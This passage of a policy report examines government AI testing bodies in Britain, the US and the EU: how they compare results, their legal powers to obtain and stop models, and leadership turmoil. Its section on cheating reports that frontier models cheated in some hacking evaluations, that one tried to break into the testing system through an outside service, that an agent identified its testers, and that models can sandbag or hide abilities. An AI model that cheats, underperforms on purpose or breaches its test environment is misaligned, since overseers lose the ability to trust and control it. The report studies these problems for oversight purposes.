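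Such studies need human volunteers and are hard to complete before a release. Their results also depend on which tools the comparison group may use, because a model may seem to help a lot compared with a search engine but only a little compared with last year's model. In November 2026, CAISSI published draft guidance on measuring uplift, which could make studies from different bodies easier to compare. Zero Energy shows the need for such work, because the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

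### Comparing laboratories

When two laboratories give the same model the same tasks, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from how they ran the tests. Suppose each runs 71 tasks five times and scores around 50%. With 355 attempts each, chance would rarely put the scores more than about seven percentage points apart. A larger gap would point to a difference in token cap, prompt, scoring method or model version, and the laboratories could compare logs to find out which.

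In July 2025 UK AISI reported on an international joint exercise in which governments tested AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The exercise was meant to improve the methods for testing agents, so it is better evidence about testers than about any particular model. In February 2026 the international network set out where its members agreed about evaluations and which questions were still open. Members met in Seoul that July to extend their advice on best practice.

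UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 jointly, so readers have little chance to see whether each team would have reached them alone. The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 are more informative because they differ between the American and joint reports.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when laboratories share their tools. The British and American bodies both use Inspect, so an undetected fault in one of its scorers could give both the same wrong answer. UK AISI's agreement with Irregular on token budgets is stronger evidence because the two used separate tasks and different limits.

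The same two organisations have since reached conclusions about GPT-6 Astra that are hard to reconcile. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In UK AISI's tests, it took over a hardened network in every completed run. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on Zero Energy, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored zero.

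This has several possible explanations. Scores on Irregular's network tasks could rise by only six points, so the tasks could not have shown a large improvement. "Hardened" may also mean something different in each test, and the router error made Zero Energy easier than planned. The two organisations could find out how much each factor mattered by swapping targets. Until then, neither result is a good basis for a general claim about how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

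### Models that cheat or recognise a test

A high score can also be wrong because the model cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute built an automated monitor to detect cheating and checked it against examples people found by hand. Every model the institute examined tried to cheat in some hacking runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

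An attempt to cheat changes the score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. The American centre's figure of 4.8% on one of its own hacking tests counted runs in which cheating had earned credit, so it is not directly comparable with the British rates. UK AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. These reviews offer reassurance only about the kinds of cheating that reviewers know how to recognise.

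Checks that took less staff time did not work well. When the institute asked models about their conduct, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning, and the institute did not have full access to that reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Manual review takes staff time just when a release deadline is close. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate a result, and the institute says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

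Faulty tests can make cheating worse. In one case, the institute accidentally set an impossible task, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system, which set off a security alert. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access after a separate incident that summer. Tighter controls prevent some kinds of cheating but can also remove tools that a real attacker would have.

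A model that recognises a test could also deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score would then be too low. By December 2025 UK AISI had confirmed that models could sandbag subtly when told to, but had not found one doing it unprompted during a test. It is already possible for a model to recognise a test. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The institute had taken initial countermeasures.

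To test whether it could detect sandbagging, the institute instructed or trained models to underperform, so it knew which ones were sandbagging. Its researchers then tried two detection methods, reading the models' answers and written reasoning, and looking for patterns in their internal activity. With small models, the internal method worked on both easy and hard tasks, while reading became less effective as tasks got harder. Both methods were least accurate with a larger model that used tools, the setup closest to a real frontier test, partly because an honest mistake on a difficult task can look like a deliberate one. Models trained to imitate weaker ones were also harder to catch than models simply told to do badly.

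### Measures of test quality

These experiments suggest four figures that a testing body could publish regularly, in addition to time to saturation.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What is public by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between laboratories | Difference between two teams' scores on the same model and tasks | Joint findings, and a few scores that readers can pair up themselves |
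| Detection of planted abilities | Share of deliberately hidden abilities that testers find, with the rate of false alarms | UK research, including a December 2025 trial of ten methods, but apparently no regular score for a testing team |
| Elicitation gap | Best score minus first score, with the time spent in between | One British case: nearly ten points after two weeks |
| Later correction | Number and size of changes to published results, and the time each took | Individual revisions, such as the doubling time, but apparently no running list |

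Testing for planted abilities comes closest to measuring whether a body finds what a model can do. Someone trains a model to hide an ability, mixes it with ordinary models, and gives the whole set to testers who don't know which is which. That person should work outside the body being tested, because a body that designs its own test can make it easy. The British and American bodies could design tests for each other.

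The exam also has to be large enough. If testers find eight of ten hidden abilities, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which is too wide a range to tell a good team from a mediocre one. Finding 40 of 50 would narrow the range to 66% to 90%. False alarms matter as much as the detection rate, because a team could detect every hidden ability by calling every model suspicious.

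The elicitation gap takes less work to measure, but a small gap may mean either that the first attempt was excellent or that the later work was half-hearted. Reporting the staff-days and tokens used for each would help readers tell which. A body could also retest a sample of models six months later, when its staff and outside users have learned to get more out of them, and publish how far the original scores fell short.

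The number of corrections a body publishes is the easiest figure to misread, because a body that publishes none may be very accurate or may never recheck its results. Penalising corrections would discourage rechecking. UK AISI itself published both the router error and the faster doubling time, which few outsiders could have discovered. The number of corrections is informative only when compared with the number of results the body has rechecked.

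## Legal powers to obtain, test and stop a model

UK AISI and the American centre can test only the models that developers supply or publish. If a developer keeps a model private, even the most skilled testers cannot examine it unless the company agrees or a law obliges it to cooperate.

A law can let a testing body demand documents without letting it run the model, or let it run the model without letting it postpone the release. The table therefore divides legal power into six parts that a reader can check against the text of a law or order.

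| Power | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to demand the model | None; developers volunteer | None in federal law; developers volunteer | Yes, including source code |
| Right to information | No mandatory incident reporting | Laws in three states | Yes |
| Time to test | Whatever the developer allows | Up to 30 days, for covered frontier models whose developers take part | No fixed period before release |
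| Power to delay or restrict release | None specific to frontier models | Export controls, which the Commerce Secretary used in June 2026 | Yes, including withdrawal and recall |
| Penalties | None for refusing access | None for refusing access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection of the body's existence, budget and leadership | None in statute | None in statute; a House bill is through committee | The law protects the powers, but not the testing staff's budget or leadership |

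The three states are California, New York and Illinois. Their laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Officials may learn of a danger through these laws, but the federal centre doesn't get a model to test.

The last row is easy to overlook because it concerns the testing body rather than the companies. It matters because a right to demand models is of little use if a minister can close the body or leave its director's post vacant.

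### Britain's voluntary arrangement

In 2024, a House of Commons committee raised concerns about reports that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The companies had agreed to this testing at the Bletchley Park summit. In its reply, the government accepted that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

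Two years later Britain still had no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report of 18 November, describes the institute's work as "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

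Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for an AI bill on 14 September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers testing by regulators before AI reaches the market, but it extends well beyond frontier models to discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). One of the report's 20 recommendations would place duties on the developers of AI systems as well as on the organisations that use them. The government had two months to answer (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026).

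Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December 2026. This suggests delay, but it doesn't address the individual recommendations. Ministers had been non-committal for months. In April, the AI minister told Parliament that the UK wanted to regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That policy could cover a hospital's diagnostic software, but it doesn't help anyone examine a general-purpose model before its release. In July, the same minister said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach and pointed out that the institute already had early access to recent core frontier models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

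Meanwhile, the government has taken a narrower route, proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and require them to run tests. Ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused. The bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

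Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more modestly, as a way to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. If the power is used mainly to investigate incidents, many tests will take place after something has gone wrong. A month after the government proposed the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed model access as a gap.

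Even a strong British power would be limited in practice, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and the committee described them as outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach". A foreign company might comply to keep its British customers, but if it left the market instead, the testers would get nothing from it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets out a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability meets a classified threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners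 together, and the stated purpose is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and public release may be later still. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before everyone else, the government would have up to 60 days to find problems, as long as officials kept their access. But the order sets no minimum for either period. It also doesn't specify how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered, although they can hardly measure its hacking ability without some access to it.

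The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing this procedure. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. NIST, which houses the civilian testing centre, has only a consultative role. In a 2026 commentary on the order in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, Daniel Remler called it "a mystery" that the testing centre was not at least a co-leader, given its experience.

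The procedure covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. It applies to models that a company plans to release, but James Sanders, also at CNAS, pointed out that developers use models internally too, for work such as research and development. He thought the order could encourage them to keep more models in-house. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri noted that the order doesn't settle what happens if the government and a developer disagree about whether a model is covered.

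Section 3 also bars reading its terms as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release. It does not affect powers under other laws, as Anthropic's experience showed ten days after the president signed the order. The order provides no new funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

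The framework may become less voluntary. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, raises the possibility that the framework will become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the government's review could then find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident, even though no statute required the review.

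### Who sets the classified standard

The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that one office sets the standard and then decides which models meet it. The federation argues that without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise would be able to catch mistakes.

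This is a serious weakness because a threshold set too high or too low could go unnoticed. If it were too high, a dangerous model would never enter the 30-day review, and its developer could truthfully say that the government hadn't designated it. With too low a threshold, reviewers would spend their time on models that added little to what attackers could already do.

There are still good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do well on them, or to score just below the threshold. Classified tests can also draw on real vulnerabilities and intelligence about foreign hackers, which officials could not safely publish. Remler accepted that the NSA had the technical capacity and expertise for the work. Sanders said that secrecy gives officials more leeway to choose which models to cover as the technology changes, but "requires much greater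 trust" in their decisions. He also noted that evaluators who keep their questions secret usually publish their methods and results, including for hacking tests.

The questions can therefore stay secret even if the body that sets the standards is public and subject to outside checks. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

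This would make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government, since many of them work for the agencies whose standard they would be checking. The NSA is part of the Defense Department. An outside review would also take time, as the federation acknowledges. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the threshold and the test methods once or twice a year, instead of reviewing every model during its 30 days.

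### The June 2026 export restriction

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them, even inside the US. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier. The company said it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone, according to the Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

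The finding that led to the order came from a private company. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS News Hour. He told them on the Friday, the day of Lutnick's letter, so officials can't have tested the finding at length before acting on it, though they may already have known a good deal about the models.

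Anthropic argued that the technique revealed only "minor" security flaws, which other public models could also find. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many security experts who had seen the research agreed and thought the government had overreacted. Officials released few details, so outsiders couldn't check either side's account. Comparing Fable 5 with other public models on the same tasks could have tested Anthropic's claim, and CAISI had the skills to do this. But news had broken that same week that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its reports.

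In June 2026, the US government could halt the release of a model, but its testing centre, CAISI, could not. The power lay with CAISI's parent department. An assessor could correctly record that the US had this power, but it is not evidence of how well CAISI tests models.

Export controls are also an awkward tool for this purpose. They restrict foreign access, and American customers lost access in this case only because Anthropic saw no other way to comply. A company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept the model running in the United States with the safeguard problem unfixed. An American export order also cannot recall a Chinese open-weight model.

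Anthropic said it believes "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments," but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would help a testing body, because someone would have to produce evidence before the government could act.

### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for a statutory process. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

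| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

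Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would give government testers the most power. They could examine models before a company used them internally, which would close a gap in the executive order. The American testing centre, CAISI, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing AI development. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

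It would also need the most staff. By IFP's costing, the centre's $10 million budget pays for about 22 employees. Placing two evaluators in each of six companies would take 12 of them, leaving about 10 for all other work, including building new tests and examining Chinese models. If Congress passed the powers without more funding, the centre couldn't carry out some of the tests the law provided for.

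Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. In early 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 14 times longer over those 18 months. The centre could recruit during that time, but it would need staff for much harder tests than it runs today.

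The other two proposals would pass most of the testing to outside organisations, and the White House has begun to do something similar without a statute. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). This could quickly increase the amount of testing. But an auditor that a company selects and pays has a reason to please it, and government officials still need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit.

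### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to a full set of powers. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on the developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will.

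A developer can tell in advance whether its model will cross the European threshold by counting its own computing operations, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The American threshold is based on a direct measure of an ability, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model has crossed it.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and further information from a developer. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can require access to the model through the developer's servers or other technical means, including source code. When it does so, it must give its legal basis and reasons and set a deadline. It can also appoint independent experts to do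 the testing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers that break the rules, refuse access to a model or ignore such an order. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to evaluate models and impose fines started a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI and to simplify others. The proposal left the power to evaluate general-purpose models in place.

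The act still doesn't guarantee a test before release. Article 92 has no equivalent of the American 30-day period, and the AI Office normally has to find the developer's information inadequate or identify a possible systemic risk before it can demand access. A developer could meet every deadline and launch its model before the office had run any tests. The office could then have the model withdrawn, but that would achieve little if the weights were already public.

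### Do powers indicate capacity?

Suppose developers release 12 important models in a year. One testing body has no legal powers but enough skilled staff to test ten models, and developers volunteer nine. Another can demand all 12 but has the staff to test only three. Giving the first body a right to every model would raise its total from nine to ten. Stronger rights would not raise the second body's total until it hired more testers.

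UK AISI resembles the first body. It had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025 without a right to demand any of them. The EU's AI Office has the powers of the second, but its position is harder to judge because its announced headcount doesn't show how many staff can test models. Its right to appoint outside experts could make up for a shortage of testers if suitable experts were available and had no ties to the developers.

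However, counting models understates the importance of these powers. The three models that developers withheld from the first body are unlikely to be a random sample, because a company has most reason to refuse when it expects an embarrassing result, is behind schedule, or is on bad terms with the government. One of those three models may be more important to test than the other nine, and only a legal power would reliably give the body access to it.

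Legal powers can also affect a body's capacity over time. Guaranteed access lets a body plan its staffing around expected releases and may make good researchers more willing to join. But a body that compels access has to justify each demand, protect the trade secrets it receives and defend its decisions in court. For a small body, this legal work could leave less money to hire technical experts such as chemists.

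### Voluntary access and cooperation

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should become an independent technical body but not a regulator, because regulatory duties would threaten the trust it relies on. A company that expects a fine may have its lawyers supply only what the law requires, while one that expects useful advice may send its engineers, switch off its filters and explain where the model is weakest. OpenAI gave similar help when it supplied UK AISI with malicious questions for testing GPT-5.5's safeguards. A statute requiring this kind of help would be difficult to write.

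But the 2024 complaints about missing access show that developers may not keep promises made at a summit when they launch a product. Chilukuri argued that under a voluntary system, national security depends on "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". A testing body that relies on voluntary access may also hesitate to criticise a developer whose next model it wants to see. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this restraint, because they would need to know which findings the body had softened or left out.

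Companies may be cooperating well today, but not necessarily because testing is voluntary. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that developers are aware of the government's "carrots and sticks" even when a framework is voluntary. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to make its models available for "all lawful purposes". Companies that hand over models after that designation or the June export order may be responding to government powers unrelated to testing.

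Separating the tester from the regulator is a possible compromise. UK AISI could examine models and advise, while another body had the power to demand access and impose penalties. This would protect the testers from political pressure over individual decisions, but it might preserve less trust than its supporters hope, because developers would know that a bad result could reach the regulator. If the institute promised to keep its findings from the regulator, developers would be more candid with it, but the regulator would be acting without the government's best evidence.

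Opponents of new powers also warn that companies may delay releases or avoid the country. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no mandatory pre-release testing, so such testing can't have caused the delays there. The EU's additional AI rules could explain at most the four-point difference, and data protection or commercial priorities could account for some of that.

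### Powers held and powers used

The June export order and the AI Act show the difference between having a power and using it. The US government stopped two models in a day using controls designed for another purpose. The European Commission gained powers designed for AI models in August 2026, but it is not clear whether it has yet used Article 92 to test a model or Article 101 to fine a developer for refusing. Four months is a short time to open a case, demand access and complete an evaluation.

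An unused power may still be effective. If developers give the AI Office early access because they know that it could insist, the office will never need to issue a formal demand. But a lack of formal demands could also mean that the office has no testers ready, or that officials fear a dispute with the US government over American companies. If the threat of compulsion is working, the number of models the office tests should rise after August 2026 even without formal demands; if it is not, the number should stay flat.

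A government could show how it uses its legal powers by publishing each year how many times it asked for a model, how many of those requests it had to enforce, how many days passed before testers had working access, and what it did when a test result was bad. It could do this without naming the companies.

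## Cases where announced capacity exceeded testing ability

A government can announce a testing body in a day and get credit for it immediately, but building one takes much longer, and few outsiders see the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the technology department had one AI researcher when the chair of the British taskforce arrived in June 2023. UK AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 by May. It says building its first sets of tests took "thousands of hours". Five thousand hours would be about three people's work for a year, which is not a great deal, but the work could not start until the institute had hired people to do it.

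Even when its tests are ready, a government testing body can't run them on an unreleased model unless the developer provides the model. A minister who promises testing before release can therefore keep that promise only if companies cooperate.

The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe a further problem, isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one without being able to do what the successful one does. They borrow the idea from biology, where predators avoid some harmless snakes because they have the colours of venomous ones. Similarly, a ministry can win money and approval by copying the laws, organisation charts and procedures that outsiders associate with good government.

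The outward form of an AI testing body includes a name, a director, a website, agreements with developers and a seat in the international network. A government can acquire all of these without testing a model. This can happen without dishonesty, because officials naturally copy the parts of a foreign institute that they can see. Most new organisations also start by copying, so "mimicry" is a fair description only if the tests never follow. The term doesn't fit the British or the American body, since both have tested many models. Their governments' announcements exceeded the bodies' testing ability for other reasons.

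### Britain's promise of testing before release

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, according to a statement published by the UK government (2023). In the same statement, governments also planned to invest in public testing, though only "depending on their circumstances".

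Ministers used firmer language in public. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the same parties "agree a plan" for tests before and after deployment. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a commitment to "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Few people who heard the speech would have realized that a company could follow the wording of the statement without handing over any models.

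In February 2024 the institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but this may have been true of only one company's models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, Politico reported later that year that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

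The companies had a reasonable objection to separate tests by each government. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that developers couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. If ten governments each tested a model for three weeks, one after another, the tests would take seven months. That is a reason for governments to test together or share results, as the British and American institutes did from November 2024. It doesn't explain why companies let a prime minister announce a commitment they were not ready to meet.

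Journalists reported the gap, relying on people close to the matter. The institute's own progress reports in those months showed growth in staff, partnerships and software. Headcount was therefore a misleading measure of testing ability. The useful figure would have been the share of leading developers that gave the institute access before release, which was one in four according to Politico.

Access improved after that. The two joint reports of late 2024 covered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in November 2025 the institute published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. By then the companies' positions had partly reversed, so a developer's past cooperation was a poor guide to its later cooperation. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships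 with testing bodies, while civil society groups worried that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments because of a new way of releasing models.

In September 2026 UK AISI lost access again, this time because the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without British tests (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

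The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories, so the actual interruption was probably longer.

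At least three models came out shortly before or during the seventeen-day interruption. The institute's staff, budget and software were the same on 25 September as they had been a month earlier. It published a test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so the interruption would have been visible only in a dated record of access requests and refusals, not in its publications.

The reversal also leaves unclear which country tests first. If the US reviews a model for 30 days and the developer launches it on the thirty-first, the British testers need access during the American review to test it before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and suggest that it put more effort into other work, such as helping private British testing firms meet a common standard. This would make the institute less dependent on the companies' goodwill,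 but it would not replace the early tests, because private firms also need access to run them.

### The American response to Claude Mythos

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026, the US government already had a plan for such a moment. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the American centre, then called CAISI, much of the work of tracking advanced models and telling other agencies what those models could do. But the plan was only a set of recommendations, and the centre had a fraction of the money that IFP thought the work required.

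According to IFP, the release largely caught the government by surprise, despite more than a year of warnings about models' hacking ability. Within days, the White House formed a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Some agencies could use the model, but others couldn't, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending the country's power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. CISA still had no access weeks after the release.

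By contrast, UK AISI published findings from its first evaluation of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, while the American agency with the most obvious need for it was still waiting for access. The American centre had also tested Mythos by July at the latest, so the US government had people who could evaluate the model but lacked a way to get it, or the testers' findings, to everyone who needed them.

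IFP's account calls for some caution because it appears in a paper arguing for a larger budget for the centre, and IFP doesn't say how many weeks CISA waited or why. There can be good reasons to limit how many organisations hold a powerful hacking tool. CISA may also have needed the findings more than the model. Defenders who know which kinds of flaw a model can exploit know what to fix first, and another agency could have passed that information on within a day. There is no public record of whether one did.

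With funding for 185 employees instead of 22, the centre could have tested Mythos faster and in more depth, but CISA would still have needed permission to use the model. Counting the days from a model's release until each agency with a duty to respond has working access would have exposed this gap. The government could have done this beforehand in a drill with a less dangerous model.

The administration responded by taking more control. Executive Order 14409 made CISA one of the agencies that design the review of covered frontier models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the White House was choosing which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. This probably made CISA less likely to face another wait. It also meant the White House could keep models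 from the British testers two months later.

### Leadership of the American centre in 2026

The centre's leadership was unstable during the same period. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April and held the post for four days. Ro Khanna wrote in his August letter for the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP that many people attributed Burns's departure to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Khanna is a critic of the administration, and officials have not given a detailed explanation.

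Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. ABC News reported that he resigned. In his letter, Khanna first describes Fall as having resigned, but later asks the Commerce Secretary to justify reports that the White House "abruptly ousted" both men. The two accounts are compatible if officials pressed Fall to resign, but nobody has publicly established that they did. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. A press report in July suggested that a nomination was still several weeks away, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader. It had a permanent director for about three of the seven months between the start of April and early November.

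The centre continued testing and published three assessments of Chinese models between July and September. A testing team can evidently work for some months without a permanent director, at least on models that anyone can download. The vacancy is more likely to harm work that depends on a leader's authority and doesn't appear in a list of reports, such as negotiating with developers, recruiting senior people or resisting an instruction from elsewhere in government.

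A change of director is not always a bad sign. Adam Beaumont was UK AISI's director in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. The institute produced some of its most demanding tests between those dates. A useful indicator would therefore combine how long directors stay, why they leave, and how long the post is vacant afterwards.

The centre's informal reporting to the White House, which two former officials described to the Associated Press in November, may have begun earlier. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. That would be around April, the month in which Burns joined and left. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move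 to the White House were to report to the same two men.

Critics worry that political officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Supporters reply that the change would bring the centre influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to the people who make decisions on AI.

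Both men's records give some support to each side. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, and a sponsor in the White House could help it get them. Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing in June, and his office asked developers to keep models from UK AISI in September. He may have had sound security reasons both times, but the centre's staff would be reporting to someone who had already restricted what they could publish.

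The Mythos episode gives some support to keeping the centre close to the White House, because test results are of little use if the officials who need them don't get them. But the centre's line to the White House could be both direct and formal. If a formal order names the person who can delay or change a finding, Congress can ask that person why they did so. An informal request leaves no record of who was responsible, and outsiders can't tell a tester who found nothing from one who was told to keep quiet. The centre could reduce this problem by recording its technical conclusions before any political official sees them and logging later changes, even if the record stayed classified.

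The public learned of these changes from anonymous officials, press reports and a letter from an opposition congressman. The centre's budget was unchanged, and its list of agreements with developers had grown from two to five. By both measures, it looked at least as strong in summer 2026 as it had in spring.

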